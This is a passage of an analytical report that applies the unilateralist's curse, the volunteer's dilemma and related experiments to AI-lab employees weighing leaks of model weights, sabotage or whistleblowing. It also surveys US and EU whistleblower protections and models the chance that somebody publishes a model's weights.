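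If few people are willing to act, each has to assume that nobody else will, so they all act. If many are willing, they start to rely on each other, which puts a ceiling on the chance that anyone acts. For a large group, the ceiling is about 1 − c/b, where c is what each person expects to lose by acting and b is what they think they would gain. For a thousand people and an initiative worth −3, the curse alone gives a 74% chance that somebody acts. If everyone in favour expects to lose half of what they think they would gain, the ceiling lowers that chance to 50%. For five people and an initiative worth −1, the ceiling is 58%, which is no lower than the chance from the curse alone, so relying on colleagues doesn't reduce the risk (author's own calculations).

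The ceiling applies to good initiatives too. If a thousand people know something the public ought to hear, disclosure is almost certain under the curse model, but under the volunteer's dilemma with the same payoffs, nobody would disclose it half the time. Diekmann notes that there is a definite answer to what a rational person should do only in a version of the game where players can talk freely. Employees who are each considering an unauthorised leak can hardly discuss who should do it.

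### What people do in experiments

People in laboratory experiments volunteer much more often than the equilibrium predicts. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, ran one of the largest tests, with 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia. Each decided once whether to volunteer, without seeing the others' choices. If anyone in a group volunteered, every member received €10, and each volunteer paid either €5 or €8. The table compares the results at the €5 cost with the formula's predictions, which are the author's own calculations.

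| Group size | Members volunteering, predicted | Members volunteering, observed | Groups with a volunteer, predicted | Groups with a volunteer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 65% | 67% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% | 52% | all six |
| 39 | 2% | 23% | 51% | the only one |
| 103 | 0.7% | 21% | 50% | the only one |

In the group of 103, people volunteered at about thirty times the equilibrium rate. Raising the cost to €8 cut volunteering in groups of three from 31% to 20%, and the share of those groups with a volunteer from 67% to 41%. In the larger groups, the higher cost made no clear difference. There was only one group of each of the two largest sizes at each cost, so the group-level evidence for those sizes is limited, but the individual decisions all show the same pattern.

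Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, also found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer. They could explain this with a model that adds random noise to people's decisions. The noise plays the same role as errors do in the unilateralist's curse.

Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, studied a situation closer to reporting wrongdoing. One player could steal 50 units from each of the others, and any victim could pay 25 units to get everyone's money back. The 252 students played many rounds in changing groups. When the number of victims rose from two to five, the share of victims who paid fell from 47% to 24%, but the chance that at least one of them paid didn't fall significantly.

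In other groups, acting cost one victim 25 units and the others 35. The victim with the lower cost acted 88% of the time in pairs and 73% of the time in groups of five, while the others mostly left it to that person. Someone at an AI company who has already resigned, or who has little money in its shares, may be in the same position. But the participants knew who had the lower cost, whereas employees often won't know which colleague has the least to lose.

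The experiment closest to whistleblowing gives a different result. In *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019) had one player divide a pot of money among the others. Some of these others, the insiders, knew the size of the pot and could tell the rest. When the pot was small, an insider had a selfish reason to speak up, because outsiders might otherwise reject an offer that looked unfair. When it was large, only altruism could explain speaking up. Close to 60% of insiders spoke up when nobody else could. When the pot was large and a second insider could also speak up, the share fell to 20%.

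If two insiders each speak up 20% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one does is 36%, well below the 60% for a single insider. If the rate stayed at 20% in larger groups, it would take four insiders to match a single insider's rate (author's own calculation). A second insider made no such difference when insiders had a selfish reason to speak up. This is worrying for disclosures that ought to happen, because an employee who reveals a hidden danger seldom gains from it personally.

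Campos-Mercade tested what makes a group more or less likely than one person to help someone. Participants with €10 each could pay €3 so that somebody with nothing would receive €5. He first recorded who paid when alone, then formed pools mostly of people who had paid or mostly of people who hadn't. The recipient was more likely to get the money from one person than from a group of two or three in the generous pools, but less likely in the less generous ones.

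He found the same pattern in 80 earlier studies of bystanders who could help someone in need. A lone bystander was more likely to help than a group in 32 of them, and the group was more likely to help in 48. The two were about equally likely to help in situations where a lone bystander would do so roughly 80% of the time, and groups tended to do better when that rate was lower. Choo and colleagues' insiders don't fit this rule, since only 60% spoke up alone and a pair was still less likely to, but the 80% figure comes from a line fitted through very varied studies.

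Far fewer than 80% of lab staff would leak weights even if they were sure nobody else could. When each person's chance of acting is small, someone in a group of fifty is less likely to act than one person alone only if being in the group cuts each person's chance about fifty-fold. None of these experiments found a drop close to that size. Giving more people access should therefore still raise the risk of a leak, though by less than the basic formula gives. The stakes in these experiments were a few euros, and no experiment has tested what people do when acting could send them to prison.

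### Has acting alone mostly been a good thing?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already hold back too much because they conform, are loyal to friends and employers, and fear punishments ranging from a missed promotion to execution. In its view, a principle of greater caution would be one more obstacle to progress. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It also names Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis.

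Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They write that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle everywhere in the past would have done more good than harm. Mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now recognise as progress, often against the wishes of existing institutions, and Bostrom and colleagues count many whistleblowers among them. In the 2013 version of their paper, they noted that the principle could be taken to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

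Bostrom and colleagues reply that the record may mislead, because people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures. The successes may have been rarer than the failures but more extreme. They add that the curse could be real even if lone action has helped humanity overall. If past scholars deferred far too much to authority, a tendency to act too often may have brought them closer to the right amount of action. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this deference has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes for originality, so the curse may be a bigger danger today.

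The essay's examples don't test the model very well, because none of the people in them was one of many who could each do something irreversible. Tubman and Schindler also opposed people whose values were abhorrent, not well-meaning people with different estimates. Petrov was the officer on duty, and hardly anyone else could have made his decision. Semmelweis did disagree with colleagues who also wanted patients to live, but a hospital could try handwashing and stop if it didn't work. A commenter on the essay adds that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, somebody else would have invented it slightly later, whereas a mistake with some future technologies could be final. Another commenter replies that people in every age could have claimed that theirs was different.

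The essay's point about existing deterrents is stronger, and the table of personal costs shows how much it matters. Suppose five people already face a personal cost of 3 and decide, out of caution, to require one more unit of value before acting. The chance that at least one of them carries out the good initiative falls from 11% to 0.7%, while the risk from the harmful one was almost zero even without the extra caution. For a thousand people who face no personal cost, the same extra caution would be far too little. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle would worsen the bias in a group already biased against acting alone. If an employee and four frightened colleagues know of a concealed danger, they may well be such a group.

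### What insiders have done so far

Several people with inside access to AI companies have leaked or taken material, or disrupted work, but few seem to have done so because they feared the technology.

| Case | What happened | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | Somebody posted the weights of the first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers | Unknown |
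| Mistral, 2024 | An employee of a customer leaked the weights of an older model | Enthusiasm, according to Mistral's chief executive |
| OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak | He said he had shared a document on safety with outside researchers to get feedback |
| ByteDance, 2024 | ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of a model | Reportedly a grievance over resources |
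| OpenAI and Apple | OpenAI alleges that a former employee took files about an unreleased product to Apple | Apparently commercial |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Prosecutors charged an engineer over a hidden recorder, and he pleaded not guilty | Not established |

Aschenbrenner's case comes closest to being motivated by safety, but by his own account he was asking for comments on a document, not trying to force his employer to act. Meta's and Mistral's model weights have leaked, but both companies had already given copies to outsiders, and nothing suggests that whoever leaked them wanted to make AI safer.

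There appears to be no public case of an employee leaking a frontier model's weights for safety reasons, though it could have happened without becoming public. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about insiders who harm them, and often have no duty to report such incidents. Weights posted publicly would be hard to miss, but a copy given to one outsider or a disruption that looked like an ordinary fault might never be discovered.

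Milder acts are much more common. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described a dangerous gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it. If 24 of them worked at the two companies, they would be about one in 670 employees, based on the LinkedIn headcounts (author's own calculation). Talking to a reporter carries far less personal risk than leaking weights, especially if the person stays anonymous. It also does far less harm if the person is wrong, so the difference in frequency could come from fear, good judgment or both.

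### How little an empty record proves

The LinkedIn headcounts for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind add up to 26,259 people. A year without a safety-motivated leak of weights therefore gives roughly 26,259 person-years with no event. If each person leaks at a rate of r per year, the chance of seeing no leaks is

e^(−26,259 × r).

The chance of a year with no leaks falls to 5% when r is 1.1 in 10,000. The record can't rule out lower rates, because a year with no leaks would be unsurprising at any of them. For a company of 5,000 people, 1.1 in 10,000 means a 43% chance each year that somebody leaks (author's own calculations). The true rate could also be close to zero, which would fit the record just as well.

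Most of those 26,259 people could not have leaked weights. If one in a hundred could, as in the earlier illustration, the record covers only 263 person-years, and the highest leak rate consistent with it rises to 1.1% a year for each person with access. A company of 5,000 would have fifty such people, so the upper limit on its chance of a leak would still be 43% a year. If that company doubled the number of people with access while other companies kept theirs the same, the limit would rise to 68% (author's own calculations).

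Even 263 is probably too many. A headcount at the end of a year overstates the person-years worked at a fast-growing company. If Anthropic grew at a steady percentage rate, its staff worked only about 2,800 person-years in the year to July 2026, half its LinkedIn headcount. Some people with access will also never have considered a leak. If either problem halved the total person-years for all three companies, the limit for a company of 5,000 would rise from 43% to 68%. The same would happen if half of all leaks stayed secret (author's own calculations). Counting earlier years would add person-years and tighten the limit, but employees had less to fear from the models of 2022, so those years are weaker evidence about the present.

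An empty record also can't show why people held back. Suppose the 263 people each made one independent decision during the year, with normally distributed errors. For the chance of no leaks to be at least 5%, the personal cost of leaking minus its true value (c − V*) must be about 2.3 or more. If leaking had no personal cost, its true value would have to be −2.3 or lower. With a cost of 3, its true value could be as high as +0.7 (author's own calculation). The absence of leaks could therefore mean that staff rightly saw a leak as disastrous, or that they were too frightened to leak even though it would have been mildly useful.

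### How often other secrets get out

Leaks from other organisations offer a rough comparison. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how often people who share a secret give it away, on purpose or by accident. He used three cases that insiders exposed, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each came out.

| Secret | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Leaks per person per year |
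|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance of internet users (the PRISM programme) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 in 10,000 |

Grimes's formula gives a secret kept by 5,000 people a 2% yearly chance of exposure at the lowest leak rate and a 51% chance at the highest (author's own calculation). The formula caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, so the yearly chance can't exceed 63% however many people know the secret. Treating each person's leak as an independent event instead raises the 51% to 71%.

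These rates could be wrong in either direction. Grimes deliberately counted too many people, including the whole staff of the National Security Agency for PRISM, which makes the rate per person too low. But he could study only secrets that came out, and including those that stayed secret would have lowered the average. His 2021 follow-up on alleged COVID-19 plots, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, reused his lowest rate and added no new cases.

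All three secrets also involved wrongdoing that outsiders had a strong claim to know about. In the FBI case, the chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before he exposed the problem. His example is a better guide to what might happen if an AI company hid a serious incident than to whether someone would publish its weights.

If all 26,259 people could leak weights and did so at Grimes's lowest rate, there would be about one leak every nine years, so a single year without one would mean little. At his highest rate there would be more than six a year, and a year without any would be very unlikely. But if only 263 people have access, even the highest rate gives about one leak every sixteen years (author's own calculations). Frontier labs haven't had dangerous models for nearly that long, so the absence of leaks so far doesn't show that their staff are more discreet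 than the FBI's.

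## How a person should correct for the curse where the model fits

Suppose the engineer finds that the model fits her case. Four colleagues who share her values could carry out the same leak, all of them have thought about it, and their errors are mostly independent of hers. She still believes the leak would do good. Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity then applies to her. Under this principle, she may still sometimes act alone, but she should become less likely to, by enough to cancel the curse if everyone did the same.

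She can follow it in several ways. Some need no contact with anybody, which matters to a person who can't safely discuss a leak.

### Asking more of her own estimate

The simplest remedy is a higher action threshold. The engineer acts only when her estimate is above some number T, rather than whenever it is above zero.

Her choice matters only if everyone else holds back, so to find T she should judge the leak as if she already knew they had held back.

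Bostrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case. The true values of initiatives follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so half of all initiatives are good, and errors have the same standard deviation. Everyone knows this and uses the same threshold. The engineer then weights each possible true value by

F(T − V*)^(N−1),

which is the chance that the other N − 1 people all hold back. At the best threshold, someone whose estimate is exactly T expects the initiative to be worth exactly nothing. The figures for two and four people come from the paper, and the others are the author's own calculations.

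| People able to act (N) | Action threshold (T) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

If all five engineers use a threshold of 1.1, the chance that at least one goes ahead with a leak worth −1 falls from 58% to 8%. But they also miss an initiative worth +1 about 5% of the time, which they hardly ever did before. Under these assumptions, only about one estimate in ninety reaches a threshold of 3.2 (author's calculations).

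The threshold rises slowly with the number of people who could act, so the engineer doesn't need an exact count. If she thinks there are 50 and there are really 1,000, her threshold is too low by one unit. That error matters, but ignoring the others altogether would be a bigger one.

How her colleagues decide matters more. Suppose her own estimate is +1. On these assumptions about half of that is probably error, so without other evidence she should value the leak at +0.5. If her four colleagues all use the threshold of 1.1, their restraint lowers her figure to about zero. If they are naive and act on their own estimates, it lowers the figure to −0.5, because each of them must have put the value below zero. Among naive colleagues she would need an estimate of about 3.3 before acting (author's own calculations). This is because, when an initiative is worth nothing either way, the negative estimates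 average −0.8. Four of them add up to −3.2, and hers has to balance them. If the four stayed quiet out of fear, their restraint is weaker evidence against the leak, and her own fear may already be holding her back as a threshold would.

The threshold also depends on the person's starting assumption. Someone who thinks leaks of this kind usually do harm, with an average true value of −1, should use a threshold of 1 even if nobody else could act, and 1.6 in a group of five (author's own calculation).

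Thresholds protect a large group only if nearly everyone uses them. If a thousand people all apply a threshold of 3.2, an initiative worth −1 goes ahead about 1% of the time. If ten of them have never heard of the curse and follow their own estimates, it goes ahead 82% of the time. With the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier, it goes ahead 93% of the time even if all thousand apply the threshold (author's own calculations). So the engineer should raise her threshold, but her employer shouldn't rely on a thousand people each doing so.

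### What fully rational people would do

Some of the problem remains even if everyone reasons perfectly. In 1998, the game theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed a closely related case, a jury that can convict only unanimously. One juror's vote to acquit changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, in which case the defendant is probably guilty. A juror who privately leans towards acquittal therefore has a reason to vote to convict.

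The same analysis applies to 15 employees who could each leak something. Suppose the leak is as likely to be good as bad, each employee has a private impression that is right 75% of the time, and everyone plans to act on a favourable impression. An employee with a favourable impression will realise that her choice matters only if the other 14 all had unfavourable ones. Hers cancels one of those, and each of the remaining 13 triples the odds that the leak is bad. Those odds come to about 1.6 million to one (author's own calculation), so she should keep quiet. Acting on one's own impression is therefore not an equilibrium, since anyone who expects the others to do it would do better not to.

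Rational people would still sometimes act. If all 15 stay silent whatever they think, the employee can learn nothing from their silence. She then has only her own impression to go on, which is 75% reliable and favours the leak, so she should act.

The stable arrangement lies between the two. People with unfavourable impressions hold back, and people with favourable ones act with some probability x. That probability has to leave them indifferent between acting and waiting, which requires

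0.75 × (1 − 0.75x)^14 = 0.25 × (1 − 0.25x)^14.

The left side is the chance, if the leak is good, that one employee has a favourable impression and the other 14 do nothing. The right side is the same chance if the leak is bad. Solving for x gives about 15%.

With 15 rational employees, a harmful leak happens 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they were naive. They fail to make a beneficial one 18% of the time. As the group grows, these figures level off at 42% and 19%, so adding thousands more rational employees would not make a harmful leak more likely (author's own calculations).

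Correcting rationally works much better than acting naively, but the result is still poor. A large group of perfectly rational people is wrong about 31% of the time, while one of them deciding alone would be wrong only 25% of the time. A majority vote among 15 such people would be wrong 1.7% of the time (author's calculations). Rational people who can't communicate don't know which of them should act, so sometimes they all wait for each other and sometimes one of them acts on a bad impression.

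The balance between carrying out a harmful leak and missing a good one depends on how bad people think each mistake is. If everyone requires themselves to be at least 70% sure that the leak is good, a large group carries out a harmful leak 12% of the time but misses a good one 69% of the time (author's own calculation).

An employee deciding whether to leak model weights can set a high threshold for acting instead of rolling a die, because real judgments come in degrees. The threshold has a similar effect, since it lets only the few people with the most favourable estimates act, and it is better at picking out the right occasions. Both methods require people to understand their situation, though, and Bostrom and colleagues think most of us are too limited as reasoners to do this sort of calculation in practice.

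### Three rules for giving up the decision

The engineer may find it easier to change what she does than what she believes. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". She can still believe the leak would do good, and argue inside the company for publication, while leaving the decision to someone else.

To cancel the curse, it hardly matters who that someone is. If everyone able to act agreed that only the tallest of them could decide, the group would be no more biased towards action than one person is. Nobody would accept such a rule, of course, and nothing would correct the tallest person's mistakes. The paper offers three more plausible ones:

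- Defer to existing institutions, such as laws or customs, if the curse would disappear when everyone did so.
- Promote a majority vote among the people able to act. If it takes place, accept the result and encourage others to accept it.
- Bring about the outcome if, and only if, you judge that such a vote would go in its favour.

Bostrom and colleagues expect the best rule to be a mixture of these, depending on existing laws and how easily people can talk to each other. The table compares several ways for five people to decide. The calculations are this report's own and assume independent, normally distributed errors.

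| How the five decide | Harmful initiative (−1) goes ahead | Good initiative (+1) missed |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| One person decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Each uses a threshold of 1.1 | 8% | 5% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| They average their estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |

An imagined vote needs no communication, and it works as well as a real one if people guess each other's views correctly. They often won't, because people tend to assume that others agree with them. Bostrom and colleagues think imagining a vote would still help, as long as the people keenest on an initiative realise that they are unusually keen. The engineer has a strong hint that she is unusually keen, since four colleagues have considered the leak and none has acted. At most labs, a vote on publishing the weights without permission would probably fail badly. The employees who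 signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development asked for much less, and most of their colleagues didn't sign.

### Who gets a vote?

Daniel Ellsberg's case shows how much the result of an imagined vote depends on who is included. Bostrom and colleagues presume that most people cleared to read the Pentagon Papers didn't think leaking them would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, he would have lost and kept the papers secret, which many people now think would have been the wrong decision. He might well have won an imagined vote that included the American public.

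There are good reasons to count outsiders. The paper describes three people who could each carry out an initiative that would affect millions of others. Two of the three are in favour and almost all of the millions are against, and it seems wrong to let the two decide. A vote among only those able to act can also be skewed, because it can exclude people who never acquired the means to take part in a project because they thought it was a bad idea. The 40 people in the earlier example who turned down work on the engineer's model don't count toward N, but leaving them out of a vote on whether to stop training it would bias the result towards continuing.

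Bostrom and colleagues also consider excluding some people from the vote. If four countries agree to abide by a vote on cooling the planet and a fifth plans to go ahead whatever the result, it seems unfair to give the fifth a say. An employee who would leak the weights even after losing the vote is in the same position. Bostrom and colleagues don't settle whether to exclude such people, but they point out that the people able to act are at least fairly easy to identify.

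Ellsberg's outsiders couldn't have voted on the papers without knowing what was in them, and telling them would have been the leak. He could only have imagined how they would vote if they knew, and a person who has already decided to leak will find it easy to imagine a sympathetic public. A more honest method is to ask a general question that reveals no secrets, such as whether a government may hide its own finding that it is losing a war. The engineer should also decide who gets a vote, and why, before she guesses the result, so that she can't keep changing the group until it agrees with her.

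If she does count the public, polls give some evidence of what it thinks. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by the polling centre AP-NORC in late September. In it, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that another poll found voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

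This gives an employee who wants to slow her company down only a weak mandate. Neither poll seems to have been about leaks or sabotage. Publishing a frontier model's weights would give them to every rival developer and could easily speed up development, so the 64% are, if anything, more likely to oppose it. Disrupting a training run would at least be a step towards the slower development they want, but people can want that without wanting an unknown employee to bring it about secretly. About eight in ten of those polled by AP-NORC thought the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control, which suggests that they see this as a job for public authorities. They don't have much faith in those authorities, though. Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

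The public would also be voting without much of what the staff know. That is a reason to tell the public more, and perhaps to imagine a vote among well-informed outsiders instead. The vote should still include outsiders, because the staff have their own blind spots and a financial interest in the result.

### Talking it over when the subject is secret

The last row in the table has the best result, and it requires the five to share what they know. Bostrom and colleagues call this a first line of defence, but they note that discussion takes time, that the people able to act may not know who the others are, and that disclosing the information is sometimes the act in dispute.

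This last obstacle is serious for AI staff. An engineer who wants an outside expert's opinion on an alarming test result can't get it without revealing the result, which can be risky. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said he had only been seeking outside researchers' comments on a safety document. Although confidentiality rules prevent some mistaken leaks, they can also stop an employee from finding out that she is wrong.

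They can also keep colleagues from learning what the others know. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes Boeing employees who had each seen safety hazards but didn't know about one another, so none could give a complete account of what was wrong. It also quotes an AI employee who believed that going to the government would have broken their confidentiality agreements.

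William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after working on safety there for three years, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that the danger of information reaching an enemy shouldn't automatically end the discussion. He says anyone who invokes that danger should be able to describe a specific threat, based on actual intelligence. He also suggests asking people about a range of hypothetical situations before any of them arises. A company could ask its staff, outside experts or the public what it should do if a model showed a certain dangerous ability, without revealing whether any model had.

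Talking may not produce agreement. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who all know each other's conclusions, can't keep disagreeing. Real colleagues start from different assumptions, and Bostrom et al. note that they often still disagree after a thorough briefing. A vote is useful at that point, but it can't correct a mistake that most voters share.

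Scientists did something like this in mid-1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing. They decided by consensus rather than a formal vote, which was possible because everyone knew what the research involved. Lab staff can hardly vote on whether one of them should leak, but they can press for a vote on the underlying policy, such as whether the company should publish its weights or pause a training run, and then accept the result.

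### Why management is an awkward judge

The obvious institution for an employee to defer to is her employer, which has more information than she does and already has a procedure for deciding. If everyone at the company deferred to management, the curse would disappear within that company.

Deferring to managers could make the curse reappear between companies. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if scientists everywhere defer to their national laws, the country that thinks best of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. Similarly, if the staff of every lab defer to their own managers, the managers with the highest opinion of a risky release decide for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that the person or procedure people defer to may be biased.

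Saunders raises a related concern in his first principle, which is to seek "as broad and legitimate authority for your decisions as is possible". At a minimum, he wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in any decision that could lead to disaster. People with vast amounts of money or power at stake don't meet that standard. He thinks people who have spent years building a system and making it safe also find it hard to consider critically what could go wrong. That might describe the engineer, so the principle restrains her as well as her managers.

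Saunders's account of OpenAI illustrates the problem. The company was drafting a framework for measuring dangerous abilities, with a top level called "Critical" for systems that could endanger humanity. The first draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release such a system. When staff objected, a senior executive asked whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for committing not to, and OpenAI made that commitment, for which he gives it some credit. But the chief executive remained the main judge of whether a system was safe enough, and could overrule the advisory group.

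This is one former employee's account, and it describes OpenAI as it was some years ago. Still, it contains evidence for deference as well as against it, because staff who objected through ordinary channels changed an important policy. Management's bias is a reason for an employee to look for a better judge rather than trust herself, and an engineer acting alone has even less authority than the chief executive.

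Saunders also sets a high standard of evidence for imposing risks on others. He suggests that the expected benefits might need to be ten times the harms, and that independent people should review the case. A secret leak can't meet the second requirement. He wouldn't condone sabotage by anyone today, and would never condone it by anyone other than a government.

### Where staff can take a concern in December 2026

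A regulator or a court has a better claim to neutrality than an employer does. Reporting to one also reduces the risk of a harmful mistake if it makes its own judgment. Suppose five employees each consider asking an agency to halt a training run, and the halt would be harmful, with a true value of −1. The chance that at least one of them reports is still 58%, but if the agency judges for itself, with independent errors of the same size, the harmful halt happens only 9% of the time. Even if thousands of people could report, that figure would never exceed the agency's own 16% chance of error (author's own calculations). An employee can therefore use a much lower threshold for reporting than for leaking, provided an agency can receive the report and act on it.

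Federal protection for AI whistleblowers in the United States is weak. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that no single federal law protects whistleblowers. The rule that protects warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" covers only government employees. Laws covering private companies generally protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and a dangerous AI model may not break any law. Most state laws have the same gap, with New York the main exception.

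The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill meant to close this gap, has been before Congress since May 2025. According to Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), it would protect AI staff who tell the government or their company about a substantial and specific danger, even if nothing illegal had happened, and staff could not sign that right away in a contract. It would not protect disclosures to the press or to campaign groups, and probably not warnings about highly speculative future harms. In June 2026, two senators proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors.

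Employees whose evidence includes trade secrets already have some legal protection. According to Wilson and colleagues, federal law exempts people who disclose such secrets to a lawyer or government officials, but not people who disclose them to competitors, journalists or the public.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, goes further. It forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. In the text published by FindLaw, they may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must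 prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

That last provision matters because motives are hard to establish. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company says her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove otherwise.

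LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes large gaps in the California law. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, by one of a few specified routes. When no law has been broken, it protects only staff who report such a danger and whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents, and nobody knows yet how broadly a court would read that job description. It doesn't cover contractors, although labs often use them to test models for dangerous abilities. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages.

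Any employee, on the other hand, may report a breach of the law itself. That includes a false statement by a large developer about catastrophic risk, or a failure to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. (The theft of model weights is such an incident if it leads to death, injury or loss of property, so the engineer's own leak could become something that her company has to report.)

For someone looking for an institution to defer to, the biggest weakness of reporting a danger to an official is that the official may not have the power to decide what to do about it. LawAI finds no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

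The European Union now has a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, which began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to model developers three weeks later. People with a professional connection to a developer can report suspected breaches through a secure, anonymous tool. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they should receive an acknowledgement within seven working days, a decision within fourteen on whether the AI Office can handle the case, and, normally, feedback within three months.

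The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission as saying that legal protection against retaliation would cover reports about the AI Act from the day enforcement began. This protection would probably help an employee in Dublin or Paris more than one in San Francisco. The office is also small for the job. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models.

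American institutions may soon be stronger. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills before Congress in early December that would each create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One would do this by placing government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and none of the bills is law. External safety auditors may arrive sooner, because a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire them. If those auditors are willing to hear from staff, the engineer would have somebody outside management to persuade.

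Saunders thinks leaving is the safest default if she has tried the channels open to her and still can't trust the people in charge. Leaving imposes no risk on anyone else, and he did so himself. But it weakens the company's judgment. Many or all of the people who spoke up with him against releasing "Critical" systems have left OpenAI too.

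## The full test applied to three decisions

Each check so far has changed one number and held the others fixed, but an employee with a real choice has to apply all the checks together. This section applies them to two hypothetical decisions, whether to publish weights and whether to go to a regulator, and to one that a writer urged OpenAI's staff to make in 2026.

### Publishing a model's weights

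Suppose the engineer is considering publishing the weights of her company's newest model, and that the true value of doing so is −3, a harm three times the typical error in people's estimates. If 1,000 people could publish them and each acted on an independent estimate, there is a 74% chance that at least one would. The table adds the other checks one at a time, keeping each earlier change (author's own calculations).

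| Step | Chance that somebody publishes |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people able to act, independent errors | 74% |
| Company restricts access to 200 people | 24% |
| Their errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 8% |
| Each faces a personal cost of 1 | 0.4% |

The last row comes from putting the earlier formulas together. For any value of M, the part of the error that everyone shares, the chance that somebody acts is

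1 − F((c − V* − √rho × M) / √(1 − rho))^N.

Here c − V* is 4, rho is 0.5 and N is 200, and averaging over all values of M gives 0.4%.

The order of the steps doesn't change the final figure, but it changes how much each one seems to reduce the risk. The personal cost would cut the risk from 74% to 3% if it came first, while correlation would cut it only from 0.6% to 0.4% if it came last. A security team therefore can't tell from the table which safeguard matters most.

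The drop from 74% to 0.4%, which looks like good news for the company, is sensitive to the inputs. The next table starts from the 0.4% case and changes one input at a time (author's own calculations).

| Change | Chance that somebody publishes |
|---|---|
| True value −4 instead of −3 | 0.005% |
| Independent errors | 0.6% |
| 1,000 people instead of 200 | 1.2% |
| Ten of the 200 have nothing to lose | 1.3% |
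| True value −2 instead of −3 | 8% |
| No personal cost for anyone | 8% |
| Everyone's errors 50% larger | 17% |
| Heavy-tailed errors, both shared and private | 22% |

The company can count the people with access, and getting that number wrong by a factor of five changes the estimated risk by only a factor of three. The inputs that matter most are the true value of publication, the size and distribution of people's errors in judging it, and how much they fear the consequences. Nobody has measured any of these for a leak of weights, and reasonable guesses about them give risk estimates that differ by a factor of more than 4,000.

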